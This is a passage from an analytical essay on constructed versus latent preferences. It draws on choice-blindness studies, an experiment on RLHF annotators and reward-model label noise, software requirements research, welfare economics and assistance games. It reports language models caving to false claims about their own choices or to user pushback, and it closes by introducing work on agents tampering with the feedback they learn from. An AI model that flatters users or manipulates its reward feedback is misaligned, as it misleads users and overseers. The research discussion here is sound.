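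The comparison avoids Chen and Risen's objection because the experimenters, rather than the participants, decided which choices to swap, and because it includes the swaps that participants noticed. Johansson and colleagues report that consistency was 43.8% when participants did not notice the swap and 82.5% when they did. These figures are harder to interpret because participants may be less likely to notice a swap when they had only slightly preferred one face.

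The 93.3% figure also doesn't measure how stable the preferences would have been without the experimenters' intervention, because participants in those trials had held the face they chose, explained what they liked about it and rated it, which may have strengthened their preference. In a second experiment without the ratings, consistency was 83.3% for real choices and 61.6% for swapped ones. False feedback therefore still reduced consistency, but by 22 percentage points instead of 37.

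Participants had also spent longer looking at the rejected face in the swapped trials, and familiarity alone can make a face more attractive. Johansson and colleagues tested this by openly giving another group the face they had rejected and letting them look at it for ten seconds. That group stuck to their original choice 78.3% of the time, significantly more often than people who thought they had chosen the rejected face.

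Believing that one chose something therefore seems to affect later preferences more than actually choosing it. Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, which holds that people learn what they like partly by observing their own behaviour, as an outsider would. Suppose the assistant records the manager's request incorrectly and writes, "As you asked, the budget now comes last." If she accepts this and thinks of a reason for it, she may want the budget last next time too. Her confirmation would then be poor evidence of what she originally asked for.

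### Shifts that fade and shifts that last

Preferences can also change while someone is still deciding. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students to rate features of jobs, such as a private office or a long commute, before telling them about two job offers. One company, Splendor, offered a private office and a short commute. The other, Bonnie's Best, offered more money and more holiday. The experimenters varied which company was in a lively part of town and which was in a dull one.

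When Splendor was in the lively area, 92% of students chose it, and when it was in the dull area, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. Their ratings of the other features then shifted to support their choice, so students who took Splendor gave more weight to the office and the commute than before. In a second experiment, ratings measured before students committed to an offer had already begun to shift, which dissonance after the decision cannot explain. This early shift was statistically clear only for students leaning towards Bonnie's Best.

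In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), the same researchers and Airom Bleicher tested how long such shifts last. In the first experiment, 28 students rated the features before choosing a job, just after, and a week later. After a week, their desirability ratings had returned to about where they started, and their importance ratings had mostly done so. Before the choice, students gave equal weight to the features on which their chosen job was better and those on which it was worse. Just after it, the difference in weight was 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 8, and a week later it was 0.4.

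The second experiment involved 82 students, two pairs of job offers and a delay of 10 to 15 minutes. After the delay, the shifts had faded in three of the four groups, but the ratings of students who chose Bonnie's Best still favoured it. Simon and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that these students may have thought harder about the choice because it meant giving up an office and a short commute for money.

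These studies also sort people by what they chose, so part of the initial shift could be Chen and Risen's artifact. But if a choice had only revealed stable preferences that the first ratings measured badly, the later ratings should have stayed at their new level. The shift faded, so something temporary must have affected the ratings at the time of the decision. A passing mood could have influenced both the choice and the ratings, although this is less plausible in the 2004 experiment, where the neighbourhood determined most of the choices.

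Other shifts last much longer. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, had people rate holiday destinations before and after making hypothetical choices between them, and again two and a half to three years later. The effect of the choices was still present in the final ratings. The two results may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Simon and colleagues asked about general features such as commuting, which a student could reassess for one decision and then forget about. Sharot and colleagues asked about the chosen destinations, and people may remember what they chose long after they forget their reasons.

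Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to someone or when the person keeps returning to the decision. Both conditions could apply to a requirement stated after deployment. The manager may never have thought about report layouts before, and she sees her choice again in each weekly report. But if she asks for the risks to come first while she is comparing two drafts, part of her enthusiasm may fade within the hour, so its strength at that moment is a poor guide to how much work the change is worth. Asking her again a week later, before she sees another pair of drafts, would give a better estimate.

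### Two hundred swaps of AI answers

Developers train many chatbots on choices much like those in the face experiments, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A program called a reward model learns from many such choices how to score answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

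Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators for choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After each choice, a new page showed the annotator one answer, labeled as the one she had selected, and on half the trials asked her to justify the choice. On four trials, the page showed the answer she had rejected. Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

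Wu concludes that human preferences are a less reliable basis for training than developers assume. But the answers were swapped only after the annotator had chosen, a step that ordinary annotation does not include. The swap did not change her original choice, which is the label a training system would have used. The 91% of swaps that annotators did not object to therefore cannot be read as a rate of labeling errors.

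She may have had good reasons for her original choice even though she didn't mention the swap. The rejected answer was up to 500 characters long, and both answers had disappeared before the new page loaded, so she may have forgotten the wording of the one she preferred. Or she may have thought the two equally good and not cared which one she had to defend. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%, so probably many of the pairs were close or the annotators were careless. Other participants may have noticed the swap, taken it for a fault in the website and carried on.

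What people wrote tells us more than whether they objected. Wu had language models trace each justification to one of the two answers, without telling them whether anyone had detected the swap, and then checked the results by hand:

| What the justification referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
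| The answer swapped in | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 | 35.5% |

Annotators clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only about a fifth of the swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. In more than a third of the swaps, the justification still fitted the original choice, so those annotators had kept some memory of what they preferred, even if they could not tell that the page was wrong.

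### Did people know and say nothing?

Two fifths of Wu's annotators showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine described the manipulation in the questionnaire but hadn't objected to any swap during the task. Some of them may have noticed at the time, but being asked whether anything seemed odd can also lead people who had only a faint doubt to remember it with confidence.

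Pupils widen when people are surprised, so measuring them provides evidence that doesn't depend on what people say. Johansson and colleagues cited eye-tracking data, unpublished in 2013, in which participants' pupils widened more at swaps they reported than at swaps they missed. Their pupils reacted no differently to missed swaps than to real choices, which suggested that they had not noticed the swaps. But in 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe, Baytimur and Bartels reported pupil and behavioural evidence that people detect some swaps they don't report.

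Wu considers it immaterial for training whether annotators notice that the page is wrong, because those who notice but stay silent "produce the same corrupted training signal". That would be true if a system replaced the original click with the answer the annotator went on to justify. The usual procedure keeps the original click, so the signal is the same whether she noticed or not. Whether she noticed matters more for what the experiment shows about preferences, because an annotator who knows that the page is wrong and types a polite sentence has not changed her mind.

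Objections can also be misleading about what people wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action, and this changed their later preferences. So people sometimes judge whether they chose an outcome by what they did to get it.

False feedback could still corrupt training data if it changed annotators' later choices, as it did with faces. Wu did not ask annotators to judge the swapped pairs again, so the experiment does not show whether their later choices changed.

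Replacing annotators with language models brings other problems. Wu calmly told fifteen models, released in 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six did so in 4% to 33% of trials. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when the conversation included the reasons for its choice, and 51.7% of the time when it included only the choice. Models gave in much more often when the user openly disagreed, saying that the other answer was better and asking them to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was then 91.4%.

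### How wrong labels affect a reward model

In the last experiments, Wu tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly reversing up to half of the labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers, then training two small reward models on the result. The margin between the scores of the better and worse answers halved with 16.3% of the labels reversed for one model and 32.6% for the other. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, changed little at first. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

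Wu treats the loss of margin as damage that the usual accuracy check misses. Some of it follows from the way these models learn. If a share p of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the difference in scores that best fits their choices is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

With p = 0.9, the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. Reversing a share s of the labels at random changes p to p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. At s = 0.1875, the 90% majority becomes 75%, and the difference halves to ln 3, or about 1.1. A still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. A smaller difference means the ranking is less certain, but not necessarily wrong.

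However, random errors did make the models less useful in practice. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each damaged model pick the best, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as errors increased. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, but the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

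Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while reversing the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. Wu expects real errors to concentrate in these close pairs because choice blindness is more common when preferences are weak. The evidence for this comes from the language models, though, since the human experiment did not measure how strongly annotators preferred one answer.

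The human experiment also gives no figure to compare with the 16% and 33% at which the margins halved. Measuring how many labels are unstable would require showing the same annotators the same pairs again after a delay and counting how often they chose differently. Wu leaves this test for future work.

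## Software requirements that appear after release

When a client asks for something new after a system is running, somebody has to pay for it, so both sides have a reason to dispute whether it is new. Berry, in *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, compares software to house building, where contractors bid low on the basic plan because they expect to overcharge for changes the client thinks of later. A client who wants the change for free will say it was obviously needed from the start, and a supplier who wants to charge for it will say nobody mentioned it, so neither account is neutral evidence of what the client originally wanted.

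### What "elicitation" presupposes

Software engineers call the work of finding out what a system should do "requirements elicitation". Their use of "elicitation" is closer than the psychologists' to the word's older sense of drawing out something already there. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, define it as discovering requirements by consulting sources of knowledge and talking to the people involved. If analysts do discover requirements this way, a requirement that appears after release is usually one they missed.

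The computer scientist Joseph Goguen called requirements "emergent, in the sense that they do not already exist", and said that they arise from interactions between the analyst and the client's organisation. Siddiqi (1994) quotes this remark, from a 1992 report, in *Challenging Universal Truths of Requirements Engineering*. Goguen returned to the subject in a book chapter, *Requirements Engineering as the Reconciliation of Social and Technical Issues* (1994).

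If Goguen was right, a different analyst would have arrived at different requirements. Siddiqi and Matthew Bickerton similarly argued that every method of collecting requirements contains assumptions about organisations and society, so different methods will not lead to the same solution. They were predicting the result of the counterfactual test, with analysts in place of systems, but they did not run it by sending two analysts to the same client.

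There is better evidence that an interviewer's questions can limit the answers. *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation* (Goguen and Linde, 1993) reprints part of a survey interview in which the interviewer asks whether the respondent is a Republican, a Democrat, an Independent "or what". The respondent answers "As a person", then "a Christian", and finally explains that they are a Jehovah's Witness. This would have been interesting in an ordinary conversation, but the survey probably recorded it as "Don't Know" or "Other". Similarly, an analyst who asks which fields should appear on a screen has already decided that there will be a screen with fields.

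But Goguen and Linde also describe knowledge that people have before anyone asks. Most people can tie their shoelaces but explain it very badly, because they learned by watching. Goguen and Linde advise that if you ask people to describe something they don't normally describe, "then don't believe the answers". They recommend recording and studying how people talk and work together. They also note that clients may change their minds once they see the possibilities more clearly, and that programmers and managers often do requirements work close to delivery or even after it. Their account therefore allows for both requirements that people already have but can't state and requirements that arise along the way.

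### Boehm's alternative to complete specifications

Barry Boehm was concerned more with when to write requirements down than with where they come from. In *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (2000), he recalled that developers used to settle the requirements before design, cost estimates or programming. He named three developments that had upset this order: IKIWISI ("I'll know it when I see it"), COTS ("commercial off-the-shelf" software, meaning ready-made products) and the increasing speed of change in information technology.

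Boehm's *Spiral Development* (2000) lists the assumptions behind the "waterfall" model, in which each stage of a project finishes before the next begins. One is that people can know the requirements before anyone builds the system. Boehm thought this was generally untrue of new interactive systems, because users asked for the screen layout of a new decision-support system usually say they'll know it when they see it. Another is that the requirements won't change much later, which is untrue in electronic commerce because technology and markets move too quickly. Boehm was right to list these assumptions separately, since a user may be unable to describe a layout even if nothing around her changes.

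Boehm proposed working out the requirements, design, plans and key pieces of code together in repeated cycles, instead of writing complete requirements in advance. In each cycle, stakeholders consider their objectives, compare alternatives, identify what could make the project fail, and decide whether to continue. The risks determine how much effort and detail each part receives. But he thought that if all the waterfall assumptions hold, it would be risky *not* to specify the requirements first.

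His main example is an information system for more than a thousand users that a large government organisation ordered from the company TRW in the early 1980s. The two sides relied largely on user surveys to set a contractual response time of under one second. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the architects found that only a highly customised design with more than 25 minicomputers could respond that fast, at a cost of nearly $100 million. The two sides then built a prototype, which showed that a four-second response would satisfy users 90% of the time, and a system with that response time would cost $30 million.

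The users presumably wanted a fast system all along. But people answering a survey have little reason to ask for less speed, and a four-second wait is hard to judge from a number on a page, much like the distortion ratings in Hsee's experiment with CD players. Trying the prototype let them judge the wait directly. It may also have changed what they would accept, because someone who had first used a one-second system might have found four seconds unbearable. Boehm doesn't report a comparison of that kind, and the project didn't need one to save $70 million.

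### What users know and do not say

Goguen and Linde's shoelaces are an example of tacit knowledge, which requirements researchers define broadly as anything a customer knows but doesn't pass on to the analyst. *Unknown knowns* (2011) gives several reasons for this. A customer may withhold what she knows because she expects to gain from doing so, not realise that it is valuable, try to explain it and fail, or not realise that she knows it. For example, a clerk might hide a shortcut that makes his job look easy, and an accountant might not think to mention that the financial year ends in March.

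Another interview might get the accountant to mention the financial year, but it would not draw out knowledge that a person doesn't realise she has. An analyst would have to watch her work. For *Knowns and unknowns* (2023), Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues held nine interviews with users and developers and observed prospective users in the maritime industry for more than 80 hours. They concluded that observation is costly but uncovers information developers need.

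Ferrari and colleagues studied how knowledge gets lost in conversation. One analyst held 34 practice interviews with 11 experts in fields such as agronomy and health care and 7 software engineers, who played customers with ideas for new systems. The researchers isolated 232 remarks that he had found ambiguous. To classify them, they adapted a framework by Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues, which starts with a unit of information *k*, such as a desire, belief or fact. Once the customer has put *k* into words, the analyst receives it only if

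accessible(k) = interpretable(k) ∧ acceptable(k).

To understand a customer, an analyst must be able to give the customer's words a meaning that fits what the analyst already believes about the project. An art historian who wanted software for attributing paintings said that he used "the connoisseurship method", a term the analyst had never heard and could not interpret. Such failures were often useful, because asking about them brought out other things the customer had not mentioned. A wrong meaning that happens to fit is more dangerous, because the analyst has no reason to ask about it and the misunderstanding may survive until the customer uses the system.

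This explains how a latent preference can stay hidden until after release, but the notation assumes that someone already holds *k*. A requirement that the customer and the analyst invented together during the interview would look the same as one the customer had successfully passed on. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that analysts sometimes contribute requirements, but leave this out for simplicity. They also asked their customers to arrive with ideas, and they say the interviews were not meant to be a rigorous empirical study.

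Observation could still help with the manager's request. Watching her read a colleague's reports before she had an assistant would be less likely to create a preference than asking her to compare two layouts. If she had always turned to the risks first, that would be evidence that she already had the preference, and it would not depend on her memory or on anyone's question.

### Design decisions under another name

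Ralph (2013), in *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development*, questioned whether many stated requirements are requirements at all. He defined a requirement as a feature that a system must have to achieve a goal. Suppose that *n* possible designs would achieve goal *g*, and that F₁ to Fₙ are their sets of features. The requirements are then the features that all of them share:

R(g) = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ.

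In one of Ralph's examples, a website that sells cameras needs a shopping cart but doesn't need the shop's name in bold. In another, a company that wants to protect its network from malware writes detailed requirements for an antivirus system. At the review, someone asks why the company doesn't switch to Mac OS or Linux. If switching would work, the supposed requirements were only features of one solution.

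The definition leads to two problems. The workable designs may have nothing in common, as when a firm could shorten its employees' hours by giving them better tools or hiring more people. Even if all the known designs share a feature, someone may later think of a design that works without it. Ralph therefore expected many projects to have few requirements or none, although his only direct evidence came from at least three projects that he had observed or worked on. *The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering* (2018) goes further, claiming that most "requirements" are actually design decisions.

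"Put the risks first" would be a design decision by this definition. If the manager wants her director to hear about trouble early, a separate alert or a warning in the subject line could also achieve that.

The formula also limits what people can learn from using a system. Adding another workable design to the list can only shrink the set of shared features, so seeing a new version that works never reveals a requirement in Ralph's sense. But use can show that a design does not work. If the director never reaches the last paragraph, the original layout comes off the list, and any feature shared by all the remaining designs becomes a requirement. The manager would then have learned something about what her goal requires without changing the goal.

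However, Ralph's argument does not establish that people construct these demands. His definition deliberately leaves out wants and preferences, which he accepts may still matter. The manager could have preferred risks-first reports for twenty years even if her goal didn't require them. His argument does undermine the inference that she must have needed them all along because she calls them a requirement.

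Ralph also worried that the word "requirement" could mislead developers. An analyst who lists "cross-platform compatibility" as a requirement may mean only that every design considered so far has it, but developers may treat it as certain and stop looking for alternatives. He also rejected the usual compromise of calling some requirements "optional", which he thought would confuse people even more.

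### Changing "might" to "shall"

Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014) tested whether presenting statements as requirements affects the originality of the resulting designs. They gave 42 postgraduate students at Lancaster University the same 25 statements about a health and fitness app and an hour to sketch a design on paper. Half received the statements as "ideas", such as "The system might measure calorie intake". The other half received them as "requirements", such as "The system shall measure calorie intake". Two judges then scored the anonymised designs from 1 to 5 for originality.

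Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) found in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* that the students who received requirements produced less original designs than the ideas group (p = 0.004; Cliff's delta = 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.74). Only one of the 21 designs in the requirements group scored above 3, compared with 12 of 21 in the ideas group. A randomly chosen design from the ideas group would score higher than one from the requirements group about two thirds of the time, and lower about one sixth of the time.

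The 2019 paper also scored the old designs for practicality and added an experiment with 34 students in Finland, in which the requirements were sorted by priority as well. The average scores were:

| Group | Originality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| Lancaster, requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Finland, ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Finland, requirements sorted by priority | 2.06 | 3.12 |

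The label made the designs less original but more practical. Whether originality or practicality matters more depends on the project.

Mohanani and colleagues call the loss of originality "requirements fixation", meaning that designers concentrate on satisfying the stated requirements and explore less. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Students rated the statements as more important when they were called requirements, but these ratings correlated only weakly with the originality of their designs, and the correlation could have been due to chance. One of the judges in the first experiment was also an author, although the designs he scored did not show which group they came from.

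"Shall" and "might" also mean different things. A designer who reads that a system "shall" measure calories learns that the client insists on it, so following the instruction closely may be reasonable. The experiment therefore differs from the preference reversals, where the two ways of asking should have been equivalent.

The experiment also did not measure anyone's preferences about the app, because the researchers had compiled the 25 statements from existing apps and the participants were designing for an imaginary client. Mohanani and colleagues argue that an analyst and a user construct short-lived preferences together during an interview, and that calling these "requirements" makes them seem more important and more certain than they are. The experiment supports only the second claim. If that claim is right, a passing wish that someone writes down as "The report shall begin with the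 risks" could become a fixed feature before anyone suggests an alert.

### Sorting five change requests

*Agile Requirements Gathering*, from the consultant Mike Cohn's company, Mountain Goat Software, distinguishes three kinds of requirements. Known requirements are the ones users tell the team about. Overlooked requirements are ones the team could have found but missed, perhaps because an interview ended early. Emergent requirements come up only when users see part of the product and say, "What would really make this great is…". Cohn compares them to a trip to the supermarket. The items on his shopping list are known requirements, and the orange juice he forgot to write down is an overlooked one. His example of an emergent requirement is the Sumo, a citrus fruit he had never heard of. He tasted one on a shopping trip and put four in his cart.

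Suppose the manager's company gives the reporting assistant to several departments and receives five requests in the first two months:

| Request | What happened before it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Send the budget figures to the finance system" | The original agreement included this, but the supplier postponed it | Known |
| "Show the order number beside each supplier" | Clerks had matched invoices by order number for years, but nobody interviewed them | Overlooked |
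| "Let me click on a figure to see last week's" | A project leader thought of it while reading her third report | Emergent |
| "List each supplier's country" | New import rules took effect in the fifth week | Changed business |
| "Put the risks first" | The manager had read two reports | Unclear |

Her request is an overlooked requirement if she had always read the risks first and a good interviewer would have noticed. It is an emergent requirement if the reports gave her the idea. If head office had just brought the delivery date forward, the business has changed, and Cohn's three categories don't cover that case.

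The other requests are easy to sort only because the middle column gives their history. A change log might record only the request, its date and who made it. "Show the order number beside each supplier" would be worded the same whether the clerks had never used order numbers until they saw all the suppliers in one list or an auditor had demanded the numbers the week before. Checking the original agreement can identify a postponed feature, but it cannot separate the other cases, since none of them would be in it. Asking the clerks now may not help much, because people can sincerely defend choices they never made. The clerks may also know that the software supplier will add a requirement without charge if they say it was overlooked.

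Even with a full history, a requirement classed as "emergent" may reflect a latent preference. Cohn had never wanted a Sumo, but he already liked that kind of fruit and would probably have bought one in any shop that gave him a taste, so his liking was latent by the counterfactual test. His categories describe what a team could reasonably have found out earlier, which helps in deciding whether the team made a mistake. A known requirement can also be constructed. If an analyst had asked the manager before delivery whether she wanted the risks first, she might have said yes on the spot, and the team would have recorded as known a requirement that the question had created.

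Sometimes the system changes the business. Berry describes Meir Lehman's idea from 1980 that software used in the real world becomes part of that world and so alters its own requirements. For example, a bank automates its work and discovers that it can handle more customers. It advertises, and soon it has too many customers to serve by hand. The bank can't go back to manual work, and it needs things from its software that it didn't need before.

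The counterfactual test is harder to apply here because it assumes that circumstances change independently of the system. With different software, the bank might not have grown, in which case it would not have made the same requests. Under the test, the software would therefore count as having created a preference. But the bank may have wanted to serve its customers profitably all along, with the software changing only what it needed in order to do so.

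### What the field figures count

Berry's figures suggest that late requirements are expensive. One comes from a 2003 tutorial by Ken Jackson, which cited a survey of 500 major projects from 2000. The survey attributed 70% to 85% of total project costs to rework caused by "requirements errors and new requirements". That range covers both causes together, but we would need to separate them, since an overlooked order number might count as an error and a clickable figure as a new requirement.

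Berry also cites work by Boehm and others that traced 65% to 75% of software errors to the requirements and design phases. These figures classify errors by when they entered the project, not by whether users could have given the right answer at that point. They therefore don't show how many late requirements people already had in mind, how many came from using the system, and how many followed from a change in the business.

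Careful preparation can make late requirements rarer in some projects. Berry's student Lihua Ou wrote a complete user's manual for a drawing program before she started coding, with Berry as the customer. The manual took nearly five months instead of the planned two, but coding and testing then took four months instead of seven. Testing revealed only two errors in the requirements, both minor. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) calls it an illusion that good engineering is enough to produce a complete set of requirements. Ou's project seems to count against this, but she had earlier prototypes and manuals to work from. Berry may already have seen enough to know what he liked, so her success doesn't show that he could have specified the program without them.

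To classify late requirements by cause, researchers would need to know what people did before the system arrived and when their circumstances changed. They would also need to compare requests from similar people who had used different versions, ideally assigned at random. A supplier that only has to decide whom to bill does not need this evidence.

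## Which preference a learning system should serve when it can change them, 2009 to 2025

Someone who acts on another person's behalf has to work out what that person wants, and that person may have given conflicting answers. Welfare economists faced this problem before AI researchers did. They had traditionally judged policies by how well they satisfied people's preferences, but experiments repeatedly showed that people's preferences depended on the question they were asked.

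### Correcting people's choices for error

In 1990, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler offered students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The median student valued the mug at $3.12. Other students received the mug first, and their median selling price was $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the gap is another instance of the endowment effect, and an economist can't tell from it which price is wrong.

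Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe the usual response, which they call "preference purification" after a phrase of the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and judges policies by how well they satisfy that corrected preference. Their main example, from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, and Sunstein and Thaler want her to make the customers better off "as judged by themselves", by which they mean what the customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

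Economists often call the corrected preference "latent", but a customer may never have had it at all, so "purified preference" is a clearer name.

Preferences are easy to purify of mistakes when everyone agrees on what counts as better. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the price list confused her, she has made a mistake. There is no such shared standard for comparing cake and fruit, so it is harder to say whether choosing one over the other is a mistake.

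In *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel proposed ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If a customer always takes fruit over crisps, but takes cake or fruit depending on which is in front, then fruit ranks above crisps, and neither cake nor fruit ranks above the other. This criterion never overrules a choice, and *Behavioral Welfare Economics* favours it because it needs no untestable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. However, it gives the cafeteria director no basis for deciding whether to put cake or fruit in front. Bernheim and Rangel suggested discarding choices people made while unable to pay attention or process information properly, but this helps only if one arrangement of the counter impairs customers more than the other.

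Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagined a doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's conflicting answers to an earlier survey. They proposed fitting a psychological model to those answers, with one part for distorted probabilities and another for an exaggerated dislike of losses. The doctor would then set both parts to their "unbiased" values and choose the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model.

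### An inner agent that nobody has observed

These methods work only if a consistent ranking remains once the errors are removed. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how such an agent would form its ranking.

They test the idea on a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is in front. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but those facts may not determine how much health the enjoyment is worth. If they don't, he makes no error by following his inclination to take whatever is in front. Removing Joe's mistakes could therefore leave his choices just as dependent on which food is in front.

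If a rational person must rank every pair of options, as a defender might insist, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap arbitrarily, and the director couldn't learn from Joe which way he would fill it.

The statistician Leonard Savage publicly corrected his own preferences. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000, and holding both preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. He asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He found that he would not, and he reversed his second preference as an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that it uncovered the only correct answer. Savage could have followed his theory equally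 well by keeping the second preference and reversing the first.

In *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman's comment on their paper, they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence of purification, basing it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on a flawless process of reasoning inside her. That removes the need for an inner agent, but Joe's attitudes could fit together whether he always preferred fruit or always preferred cake.

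*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts approaches by the principle they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some rely on consumer sovereignty, and others require that welfare not depend on context. When Joe's choices change with the arrangement of the counter, the director cannot fully respect both principles.

Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor who must decide today can use a tidy model of her patient's preferences, as long as she doesn't claim that the patient already had those preferences. An AI assistant that stores "prefers risks first" after one remark from the manager is also regularising. The stored line may be useful for writing next week's report even if it doesn't describe a preference she already had.

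### Imposing axioms in advance

Some AI researchers would correct people's preferences more firmly. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that people are better at stating principles of rational choice than at following them. They therefore recommend that developers avoid training systems to match observed behaviour where possible, and instead set explicit axioms before deployment. Their main example is transitivity, which people generally accept but often violate in experiments, especially when there are many options.

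Rodemann and colleagues recommend a way of asking that rules out such contradictions. After each answer, the program adds every preference that follows by transitivity, and it never asks about those pairs. The final ranking is bound to be transitive. But suppose that someone's choices go in a circle, so that she would take A over B, B over C, and C over A:

| Questions the program asks | Her answers | Ranking it records |
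|---|---|---|
| A or B? Then B or C? | A, B | A, B, C |
| B or C? Then C or A? | B, C | B, C, A |
| C or A? Then A or B? | C, A | C, A, B |

The program stops after two questions because it infers the third answer from the first two. The order of the questions therefore determines which option comes first, and the program skips the one question that would have revealed the circle in her answers. Rodemann and colleagues think such circles usually come from a lack of oversight. If so, and if she has a true ranking and would get just one of the three answers wrong, one row of the table is right and the other two are wrong. The program cannot use the axiom to determine which row is right.

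They also cite the money pump in support of transitivity. Infante and colleagues answer that a person can be safe from money pumps without consistent preferences. Someone who refuses every trade, whatever she owns, can never lose money that way.

There is little empirical evidence for relying on axioms. Rodemann and colleagues compared two ways of generating text from the same language model. The first did better on a measure of similarity to human writing, and the second did better on a measure of coherence and variety. Of the human judges, 66% found the second method's text more coherent. This shows that resemblance to human writing can be a poor target, but the test still relied on observed human preferences to decide which measure was better.

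Rodemann and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kirk and others as a reason to distrust observed preferences. In that study, people's preferences in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey. The difference could equally be a reason to distrust the survey, since people answered it before they had the conversations.

### A preference as a fixed unknown

Computer scientists had made a similar assumption for a different purpose. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng developed around 2000, a program observes someone's actions and infers her reward function, which scores outcomes by how good they are for her. The program treats her actions as optimal or nearly optimal.

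Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this one-sided watching into a game for two players, now often called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in turn or together, and both receive the same reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

Here, s is the state of the world, aᴴ is the human's action, aᴿ is the robot's action, and θ is what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior probability for each possible θ and updates it by watching her. The robot's score depends on θ, which gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the human a reason to teach it.

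In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. If she makes the two items she values most, two paperclips, the robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, guesses 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. She would do better to make one of each, so that the robot learns she has little preference between them and makes 50 of each.

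The model deals well with the fact that people's actions can be misleading evidence of what they want, but it assumes that they want something definite. A woman who had never thought about paperclips would still have to make two items, and the robot would treat them as evidence of a θ that she didn't have. The model also defines θ as "static", so nothing either player does can alter it, and even ninety paperclips on her desk couldn't change how much she liked them.

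*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to solve the game and no longer requires the human to be fully rational, but the human still knows a fixed reward parameter θ that the robot has to learn.

### When the agent chooses whom to ask

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may have a reason to prefer some answers to others, even if every answer is sincere. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when this happens, building on Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter's analysis of what they called feedback tampering.

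In their definitions, the history h is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. An environment μ determines how likely each observation is after each action, and ξ gives the agent's initial probabilities for the possible environments. The learning process ρ turns a history into probabilities for the possible reward functions, written P(R | h, ρ).

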